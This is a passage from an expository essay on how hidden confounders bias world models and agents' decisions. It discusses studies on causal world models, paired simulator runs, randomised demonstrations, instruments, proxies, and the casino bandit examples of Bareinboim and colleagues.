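Yang and colleagues stress that a hidden fact does harm only if it also influences the demonstrator. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that half the blocks on a table are heavy and half are light, but they all look the same on camera. A gentle push moves 80% of light blocks and 10% of heavy ones, while a hard push moves 90% and 70%. If the human demonstrator cannot tell the blocks apart either, gentle pushes in the records succeed 45% of the time and hard pushes 80% of the time, the same rates a robot would get by pushing blocks itself.

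Now suppose the operator can read each block's weight from a label that the camera does not see. He pushes 90% of the light blocks gently and 90% of the heavy blocks hard. The success rates in the records are then

- gentle push: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%
- hard push: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%.

A planner that relied on these records would slightly prefer the gentle push and move 45% of blocks instead of 80%. The weight was also hidden from the camera in the first case, but it caused no error there.

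*WhatIf* describes an experiment that would deliberately break the last condition by letting the demonstrator see something the model cannot, but reports no results. Even when all the conditions hold, the equation covers only the histories and actions that the demonstrator might have produced. Yu points out that a planner searching for the action with the best predicted result may reach situations where the model has to extrapolate.

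### How much error a hidden factor adds

A language-model agent that coordinates a payment service and a shipping service may learn from its records that a shipment follows every payment update, and still be wrong about what happens when it changes the payment itself. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) measures how much such errors harm agents that coordinate several tools.

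Their first theorem splits a model's average squared error under intervention into the unavoidable error of the best possible prediction and the squared difference between the observational and interventional predictions. In the smoking example, suppose an experimenter makes randomly chosen people smoke. The correct forecast of cancer, 32%, has an average squared error of 0.32 × 0.68, or 0.218. The observational forecast of 45.3% adds the square of 0.133, which is about 0.018. The total error goes up by only 8%, although the forecast is wrong by 13 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the total could easily miss a mistake large enough to change the woman's decision.

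In a simple linear model, the extra error is (γ × m)². Here γ is how strongly the hidden factor influences the outcome, and m is the difference between the factor's expected value after observing the action and its expected value after setting the action. Doubling γ therefore quadruples the extra error.

Song and Cai then simulated a system with a true hidden confounder and varied its strength, γ. As γ rose from 0 to 1, the squared error of a model trained on observations rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a second model with the correct causal structure built in stayed at about 0.040. The second model's low error shows what is possible when the structure is already known, but it is not evidence that the structure can be found in confounded records. The gap between the models' errors also grew from 1.259 to 4.764 as they predicted further ahead. It changed less regularly with the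 length of the causal chain, and was 3.39 for one step, 3.23 for two and 4.24 for eight.

The advantage of the causal model fell from 0.254 to 0.132 when the recorded action became a better indicator of the hidden factor. This is harder to interpret, because a stronger link between the factor and the action usually makes the action more misleading, which might be expected to increase the advantage. The drop could occur if the stronger link also spreads the recorded actions over a wider range, so that an action of a given size is weaker evidence about the factor. Song and Cai describe the simulation too briefly to confirm this.

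Their tests on agent benchmarks do not involve a known hidden confounder. They built a system called Causal Compose, which looks for causal links between an agent's tools and uses them to check proposed actions. On 134 household tasks in a text-based environment, agents with this system succeeded 49.6% of the time, compared with 37.3% for agents with a world model based on observed sequences and 41.8% for agents with no world model. On customer-service tasks for a shop, agents succeeded 54.9% of the time with Causal Compose and 33.3% with the sequence-based model.

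Better causal knowledge is only one possible explanation of these gains. Agents that had the true causal structure did worse than Causal Compose on both sets of tasks. In a separate test, drawing the agent's attention to its current goal raised success from 45% to 75% without changing the causal information.

Causal Compose also treats the agent's own actions as "intervention-like evidence". It keeps a link between two tools if at least one check detects the expected response. Song and Cai prove that with enough checks the system will find every true link, but the proof does not rule out false ones. If some hidden event led the agent to update payments and also triggered shipments, updates and shipments would keep occurring together, and the system could mistake the shipments for an effect of the updates.

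### Prediction error and effect error

A planner, like the woman deciding whether to smoke, needs only the difference between the results of its possible actions. A world model can predict logged results well and still get this difference wrong. *Do-JEPA*, a preprint by Resani and Shi (2026), measures these two kinds of error separately.

The method requires a simulator that can save its complete state. From one saved state, the simulator runs forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing. The random events are the same in both runs, so any difference between the results is due to the action. The researchers train a world model to predict both this difference and the results themselves. They compare it with a control model trained on the same runs as separate examples, so any advantage over the control must come from comparing the runs.

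They used two simulated tasks in which a robot pushes a block, Push-T and CausalWorld, and trained the models on images. The table shows how the models trained on differences compared with the controls:

| Task and training | Effect error | Ordinary prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, further training of an existing model | 28% lower | 40% lower (squared error) |
| CausalWorld with changed physics, trained from scratch | about 20% lower | about 51% higher |
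| CausalWorld with changed physics, further training of an existing model | 13% lower | almost unchanged |

Prediction error can be a poor guide for choosing between models. In the second row, the model with the higher prediction error is better at predicting what actions do. The Push-T gain depended on the test. On 5,000 new pairs of runs, most of which barely moved the block, effect error was only 11% lower. Among the pairs in which the block did move, errors in its predicted displacement were 3% higher than the control's.

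In another test, the researchers gave one of the models exact positions, with some noise added, and a set of irrelevant variables. These variables were strongly correlated with how the robot touched the block during training, and the researchers reversed the correlation in the test. The model's squared prediction error roughly tripled, while its effect error rose by only 2%.

The misleading variables in these tests change what the model observes, for example through a pattern drawn into the image, but do not affect how the block moves. A model that perceived the block perfectly could ignore them, whereas perceiving the gate and the button perfectly would not help anyone who could not see the warning light. *Do-JEPA* therefore tests resistance to a looser kind of spurious correlation, rather than to hidden confounding in the strict sense.

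Running the same state twice does not remove every effect of a true confounder either. Suppose the simulator reruns each state in which the operator pushed gently, this time without a push. Blocks do not move by themselves, so the average difference in success is 73 percentage points, the success rate in the operator's records. For randomly chosen blocks, the average difference would be 45 points. Each comparison is correct for its own block, but the operator mostly chose light blocks for gentle pushes. To get the average for randomly chosen blocks, the researchers would have to choose the pushes independently of weight or include weight in the model's input.

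Paired runs, in which a simulator tries two actions under identical conditions, show how often switching actions would help or harm in the same situation. Yang and colleagues prove that the success rate of each action does not determine this. For example, two pushes that each work half the time may work on exactly the same blocks, so that switching never matters, or on opposite ones, so that it always does. Ordinary experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because a real robot cannot try both pushes on one block under identical conditions. An agent that only needs to choose the action with the better average result does not need this information.

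Latent-action models learn from video without any record of the actions. They compress the change between two frames into a short code, which stands in for the missing action, and use the code to predict the second frame. The code need not describe what the agent did. If people walking in the background cause most of the change, a short code reduces prediction error most by describing them. The model may then predict video well but give a planner no way to move the robot. Background motion is a confounder only if it affects both the operator's actions and the outcome, as when passers-by make the operator stop and also knock over the blocks. A small set of videos with recorded actions would help show which parts of the code correspond to the robot.

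### Randomising the demonstrator's actions

The most direct remedy for a hidden factor is to make some actions random. Ghosh (2026), in the preprint *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied how the amount of randomness affects what a world model learns. In the training data, each agent acted at random with probability σ, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, and otherwise followed an expert policy.

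The study used three simulated tasks for groups of agents. In one, the agents had to open two doors in the right order. In another, they had to reach their goals without colliding. In the third, two agents had to pass each other in a narrow corridor with one recess. Ghosh analysed 1,240 trained models, comparing a model that first estimates a causal graph against five alternatives, including one that uses no graph.

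More randomness led to better predictions when the agents behaved very differently from the demonstrations. In the collision task, it reduced the error by up to a factor of 100. Models with more accurate causal graphs also predicted better (correlation 0.62), but this correlation disappeared among models trained with the same amount of randomness, σ, and the model without a graph did just as well on the same data. Randomness had improved both the graphs and the predictions. The graph was useful mainly when agents could see only part of their surroundings, and using a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than using none.

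More random training data did not make the models robust to a new layout. When Ghosh rearranged the layout, the typical error rose to 1.9 times its original value for σ = 0.01 and 5.3 times for σ = 0.99. Each ratio is relative to the model's own error on the original layout, so the higher ratio may partly reflect a lower starting error in the models with more random data.

Ghosh describes the agents' unrecorded intentions as a confounder, but assumes that they influence the next state only through the agents' actions. Under this assumption, the intentions cause no further confounding, because the records include every agent's action. The main problem with purely expert data is that the agents always do the same thing in the same situation, which violates positivity. The experiment therefore tests the effect of actions missing from the data more than the effect of a hidden factor like the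 light at the gate.

A short calculation shows what partial randomness would achieve at the gate. Suppose the worker follows the light with probability 1 − σ and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to press. In the world where the button does nothing, the records would show the gate opening after a press with probability

(1 − σ) + σ/2 = 1 − σ/2.

The correct figure for a new agent is 50%. With σ = 0.5 the records give 75%, so half of the original error remains. If the records mark which presses the coin decided, an engineer can use only those presses and, with enough data, get the correct figure for any positive σ. Without the marks, the worker's informed choices still bias the average.

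Ghosh found that random actions sometimes disrupted the cooperation that the model was supposed to learn, especially in the narrow corridor. The preprint advises against uniform randomisation outside simulation unless a separate safety system is in place.

### Recording what the demonstrator saw

Where randomisation is too risky, engineers can record the information that guided the demonstrator. If the records include each block's weight, one can calculate the success rate for each weight separately and then average the rates according to how common each weight is among all blocks. For the gentle push this gives

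0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 45%,

which is what a robot that cannot read the labels should expect. A robot that can read them should use the rate for the block in front of it.

This remedy requires records of everything that influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome. It also requires some variation in what he did with the same information. The 45% depends on the few heavy blocks that he pushed gently.

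The records of the worker at the gate lack such variation, because he always pressed the button when the light was on and never when it was off. Even if the records included the light, they would be the same whether or not the button worked. The light would no longer be a hidden factor, but the records would still contain no press with the light off. One such press would be enough to show whether the button worked, since the gate would open only if it did.

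### Instruments and proxies

Sometimes nobody can record the hidden factor, but the records include another variable that influenced the demonstrator's choice. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument if it is independent of the hidden factor and affects the outcome only through the action.

Suppose that each day a manager draws lots to decide whether to pay the worker a bonus for pressing the button. On days without a bonus he presses only when the light is on, which is half the time. On bonus days he also presses on 40% of the occasions when the light is off, so he presses 70% of the time in total. If the button works, the gate will open 50% of the time on ordinary days and 70% on bonus days. If it does not work, the gate will open 50% of the time on both. Dividing the change in the gate by the change in pressing gives the effect of the button:

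- if the button works: (70 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 1
- if it does not: (50 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.

This calculation does not require knowing about the light. But a world model will not do it automatically if an engineer just adds the bonus to its inputs. In the world where the button does nothing, such a model would predict that the gate opens after 71% of presses on bonus days and after every press on other days, although the correct figure is 50% on both kinds of day.

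The method fails if the bonus affects the gate other than through pressing, for example because the worker also oils the hinges on bonus days. It is also unreliable when the instrument has little influence on pressing. If the bonus raised pressing by only two percentage points, a chance difference of one point in how often the gate opened would change the estimated effect by 50 points. If the bonus raised pressing by 20 points, the same difference would change the estimate by five.

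An instrument also reveals the effect only in the cases where it changed the action. This doesn't matter in the gate example, because the button either always works or never does. But if an incentive led the operator to push only some of the light blocks harder, we would not learn what happens when heavy blocks are pushed harder.

A proxy is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden factor imperfectly, like the genetic test in the smoking example. Grouping smokers by test result lowered the cancer forecast from 45.3% to 37%, closer to the correct 32%. A forecaster who knows the test's error rates can remove the remaining error.

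With the error rates given earlier, the expected number of positive results in a group of n people is 0.9 times the number of carriers plus 0.1 times the number of non-carriers. Rearranging this gives

carriers = (positives − 0.1 × n) / 0.8.

Of the 380 smokers, 230 would test positive on average, which implies 240 carriers. Of the 172 smokers with cancer, an average of 132.4 would test positive, which implies 144 carriers. The risk for carriers who smoke is 144/240, or 60%, and the same method gives 20% for non-carriers who smoke. In the population of 1,000, the expected 340 positive results imply 300 carriers. The forecast is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 32%, although nobody has observed the gene.

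The calculation assumes that the test is equally accurate for smokers and non-smokers, and for people with and without cancer. If the test's error rates are unknown, one can sometimes use a second proxy instead, but only under further assumptions about how the two proxies relate to the gene, smoking and cancer. The proxies must also be detailed enough to distinguish the relevant values of the hidden factor. A test with two possible results could not distinguish people with zero, one and two copies of a gene, so one could not use it in this way to correct a forecast that differs among all three groups.

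## When the agent's own inclination reveals the hidden factor

A hidden factor that influences an agent's choice also influences what the agent feels inclined to do before it chooses. The inclination is therefore a proxy for the factor, and the agent may be able to consult it without extra effort. Sometimes the agent should then go against its inclination. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino where gamblers could triple their win rate by doing so.

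### The casino

The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Its owners have noticed that a gambler's choice depends on whether he is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Each of the four combinations is equally likely. The gamblers do not realise that these things influence them, but the owners do, and they install machines that sense whether the player is drunk and adjust the odds:

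| Gambler | Lights | Machine he is inclined to play | Win rate on M1 | Win rate on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

In every row the gambler prefers the machine that pays less. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine, the average of 10% and 20%. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, so a state inspector recruits gamblers and assigns each one a machine at random. These gamblers win 30% of the time on both machines, so the casino passes the inspection.

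The evidential prediction is thus 15% for each machine. The expected-chance prediction, for someone with no clue about the hidden factors, is 30% for each. Neither prediction gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine, but he would win 45% of the time if he always played the machine he was not inclined to play.

In the smoking example, a woman who learned whether she has the gene would change her forecasts, but the difference between them would stay the same. In the casino example, the hidden factors determine which machine is better.

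### Using the inclination

The gambler should stop just before he plays and notice which machine he was about to choose. He treats this as an observation about the hidden factors, and then asks how well each machine would pay people with the same inclination. If x′ is the machine he is inclined to play, he should play the machine x with the highest value of

E[Y_x | x′],

where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the win rate that x would have if everyone inclined to play x′ played x instead. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call the rule the regret decision criterion.

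Suppose he is inclined to play M1. He must then be either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and these are equally likely. His predictions are

- if he plays M1: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 15%
- if he plays M2: 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 45%.

This is Skyrms' formula with the four rows of the table as chance hypotheses. The gambler begins with a credence of 25% in each row. When he notices his inclination, he rules out two rows and raises his credence in each of the other two to 50%. He uses these new credences for both machines.

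### Why randomised data are not enough

The inspector's experiment gives the average win rate of each machine over all inclinations. For M1, this average is

E[Y_M1] = E[Y_M1 | M1] × P(M1) + E[Y_M1 | M2] × P(M2),

where P(M1) and P(M2) are the shares of gamblers inclined to play each machine. With the casino's figures, 0.30 = 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5. But the inspector learns only the 0.30, which would also fit win rates of 30% and 30%, in which case inclinations would not matter, or 45% and 15%, in which case gamblers should follow them.

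When there are only two machines, records of ordinary play supply the missing information. The people who choose M1 on the casino floor are the people inclined to play it, so their win rate, 15%, is E[Y_M1 | M1]. The win rate on M1 for people inclined to play M2, E[Y_M1 | M2], must then be (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5, or 45%.

With more machines, this calculation has too many unknowns. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a casino with four machines, where gamblers win 20% of the time if they follow their inclinations, 40% if they play at random, and 60% if they make the best use of their inclinations. Each machine has four win rates, one for each inclination. The records give one of these rates, and the experiment then determines only the sum of the other three.

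A gambler can still find all of them by experiment if he notes his inclination before picking a machine at random. Forney and colleagues prove that this works for any number of actions. The inspector could have done the same by asking each recruit which machine he had been about to play. Likewise, randomising a demonstrator's actions to train a world model loses this information unless the records include what the demonstrator had been about to do.

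### Simulated gamblers

Bareinboim and colleagues compared three simulated players, all based on Thompson sampling. One ignored its inclination. Another kept a separate estimate of each machine's win rate for each inclination. The third did this too, but it began with the win rates from ordinary play already filled in, and it discounted whichever machine currently looked worse. The table shows how many wins each player lost, on average over 1,000 games of 1,000 rounds, compared with someone who could see the hidden factors:

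| Player | Casino described above | Casino with other payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Uses its inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also uses records of ordinary play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Random play would lose 0.15 wins per round, or 150 in total, so the player that ignored its inclination learned nothing useful in the first casino.

In the second casino, M1 pays 40% to the people who choose it and M2 pays 15%, but under random assignment M2 pays slightly more, 37.5% against 35%. A gambler inclined to play M1 would get 60% from M2. He might stay with M1 if he compares 40% with 15%, but the 15% comes from people inclined to play M2.

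Reviewers of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* doubted that its method was new. In the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer wrote that if a player can observe its inclination, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which a player sees some relevant information before each choice. The reviewer also asked why only the third player had the earlier records. In their reply, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that a contextual method works if it treats the inclination as the context. They claimed that their new contribution was the distinction between the intended action and the executed one, which shows where the earlier records belong. The large improvement in the table therefore comes from using the inclination, and the smaller one from starting with the earlier records.

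Another reviewer asked how the method would do when inclinations are irrelevant. A player who knows every win rate can't do worse by taking its inclination into account, since it could always ignore the inclination, but a player who is still learning can, because it has to estimate four win rates instead of two.

Forney and colleagues reduce the cost of learning by combining all three kinds of data. Suppose a player in the four-machine casino knows that the first machine pays 20% to gamblers inclined to play it and 40% on average, and has learned that it pays 30% and 50% to gamblers with two of the other inclinations. Since all four inclinations are equally common, the remaining win rate must be

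4 × 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.30 − 0.50 = 60%.

The player averages such calculated values with its own direct estimates, giving more weight to whichever vary less. Over 3,000 rounds it lost 42 wins, compared with 65 for a player that used its inclination and the ordinary records but not the experiment. Random play would have lost about 600.

### What the act adds once the agent knows its inclination

Write I for the agent's inclination. If the hidden factor can affect the final choice only through I, then

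P(Ch_A | A, I) = P(Ch_A | I).

Once the agent has updated on its inclination, doing A gives it no further evidence about the chances. Forney and colleagues build this condition into their definition of the problem by making the player's strategy depend only on its past results and current inclination. A gambler who is inclined to play M1 but switches to M2 should expect to win 45% of the time whether he conditions on playing M2 or treats it as an intervention, so he doesn't need to decide whether his choice counts as one.

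The tickle defence relies on the same condition, with an urge in place of the inclination. In the casino, a gambler who follows either evidential or causal decision theory chooses badly if he has not noticed his inclination and well if he has. The beliefs he holds fixed when he supposes an intervention should already reflect what he was about to do.

The condition fails if the agent misjudges its inclination and the real one still affects what it does. As an illustration, suppose a gambler identifies his inclination correctly 80% of the time, and that he now thinks he is inclined to play M1. His predictions are

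- if he plays M1: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 21%
- if he plays M2: 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 39%.

He decides on M2, but half the time he gives in to his real inclination, so his act is again evidence about the hidden factors. If he plays M1, he must have been inclined to play it, and his chance of winning is 15% rather than 21%. If he plays M2, the probability that he was inclined to play M1 falls from 80% to two thirds, and his chance of winning is 35% rather than 39%.

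Even if the gambler never gives in, misjudging his inclination lowers his win rate. Playing against his apparent inclination wins 39% of the time if he is right about it in 80% of cases, and 30% if he is right in half of them, which is no better than playing at random. As with the genetic test for smokers, knowing the error rate lets one work out the true win rates of 15% and 45%, but the gambler can't use it to determine which inclination he has today.

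### Inclinations that reveal too little

An agent can know its inclination perfectly and still learn nothing useful from it. Forney and Bareinboim (2018), in *Counterfactual Randomization*, give an example with two doctors who choose between drugs A and B. The patient's social status and whether the patient has asked for a drug both affect recovery, and the four combinations are equally common. One doctor is swayed by both, the other only by status:

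| Status | Request | First doctor's inclination | Second doctor's inclination | Recovery with A | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | A | A | 70% | 90% |
| Low | Yes | B | A | 80% | 70% |
| High | No | B | B | 60% | 70% |
| High | Yes | A | B | 70% | 50% |

Whatever the first doctor is inclined to prescribe, each drug cures 70% of her patients. Her inclination rules out two rows, but each drug's cure rate still averages 70% over the other two. If she compared her records with a randomised trial, she would find no sign of a hidden factor. The second doctor can cure 72.5% of patients by always prescribing the drug she was not inclined to prescribe. Someone who knew both doctors' inclinations could identify the row and cure 77.5%.

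Borrowing another person's records is risky for the same reason. If the first doctor combined the second doctor's records with the trial, she would calculate that going against her inclination cures 80% of the patients she is inclined to give A, when the true figure is 70%. Filling in win rates from ordinary play assumes that other people's inclinations respond to the hidden factors the same way one's own do. Forney and Bareinboim therefore propose grouping together decision-makers who intend the same choices in the same cases.

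An agent's inclinations can also change as it learns. Suppose a gambler has gone against his first impulse so often that his first impulse is now to choose the better machine. If he keeps going against it, he will switch to the worse machine, and his win rate will fall back to 15%.

### When nobody can observe the inclination

Sometimes an inclination becomes visible only after the decision. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) adapts the casino example to medicine. In its version, rich patients are healthier and always take a certain treatment, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. A patient who takes the treatment without a prescription must therefore be rich. This is known too late to guide that patient's prescription, but it helps separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of wealth.

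Another option is not to intervene on the decision that the hidden factor influences. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a formal example that one can picture as a game. Your assistant can see a hidden coin, but you can't. You win if the call of heads or tails differs from the coin. You can give the assistant one of two instructions, and under one of them he always calls the opposite of what he sees. If you give that instruction, you win every time, but if you make the call yourself, you win half the time, however long you practise, because your intervention makes the call independent of the coin.

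Raghavan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, study more generally when an experimenter can change an action without erasing the natural choice. In one example, software issues speeding tickets from video and may be biased against cars of certain colours. Auditors can edit the footage so that a blue car looks red. The software then reacts to a red car, but the owner's driving and choice of a blue car are unchanged. Raghavan and Bareinboim also prove that the best strategy using such methods is at least as good as the best one that only sets actions from outside. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, extend this work with algorithms that discard actions not worth trying while keeping at least one optimal action. They require the experimenter's abilities to be stated explicitly, because a well-defined quantity such as E[Y_x |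 x′] may still be impossible to measure.

A learned program may have no inclination that reveals a hidden factor. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that the conditional probabilities an agent estimates from its own interactions already represent the effects of its actions. This is right for a program that chooses using only its records and random draws, like the model in the prize-or-frog game, but for the same reason, such a program's inclinations carry no information about hidden factors. In the casino, it would correctly learn that each machine pays 30%, and it could do better only by asking a gambler which machine he was about to play. A robot's planner might get similar help from another part of the robot. If a low-level controller reacts to the battery's temperature and the planner can't access that reading, the route the controller favours is evidence about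 the battery.
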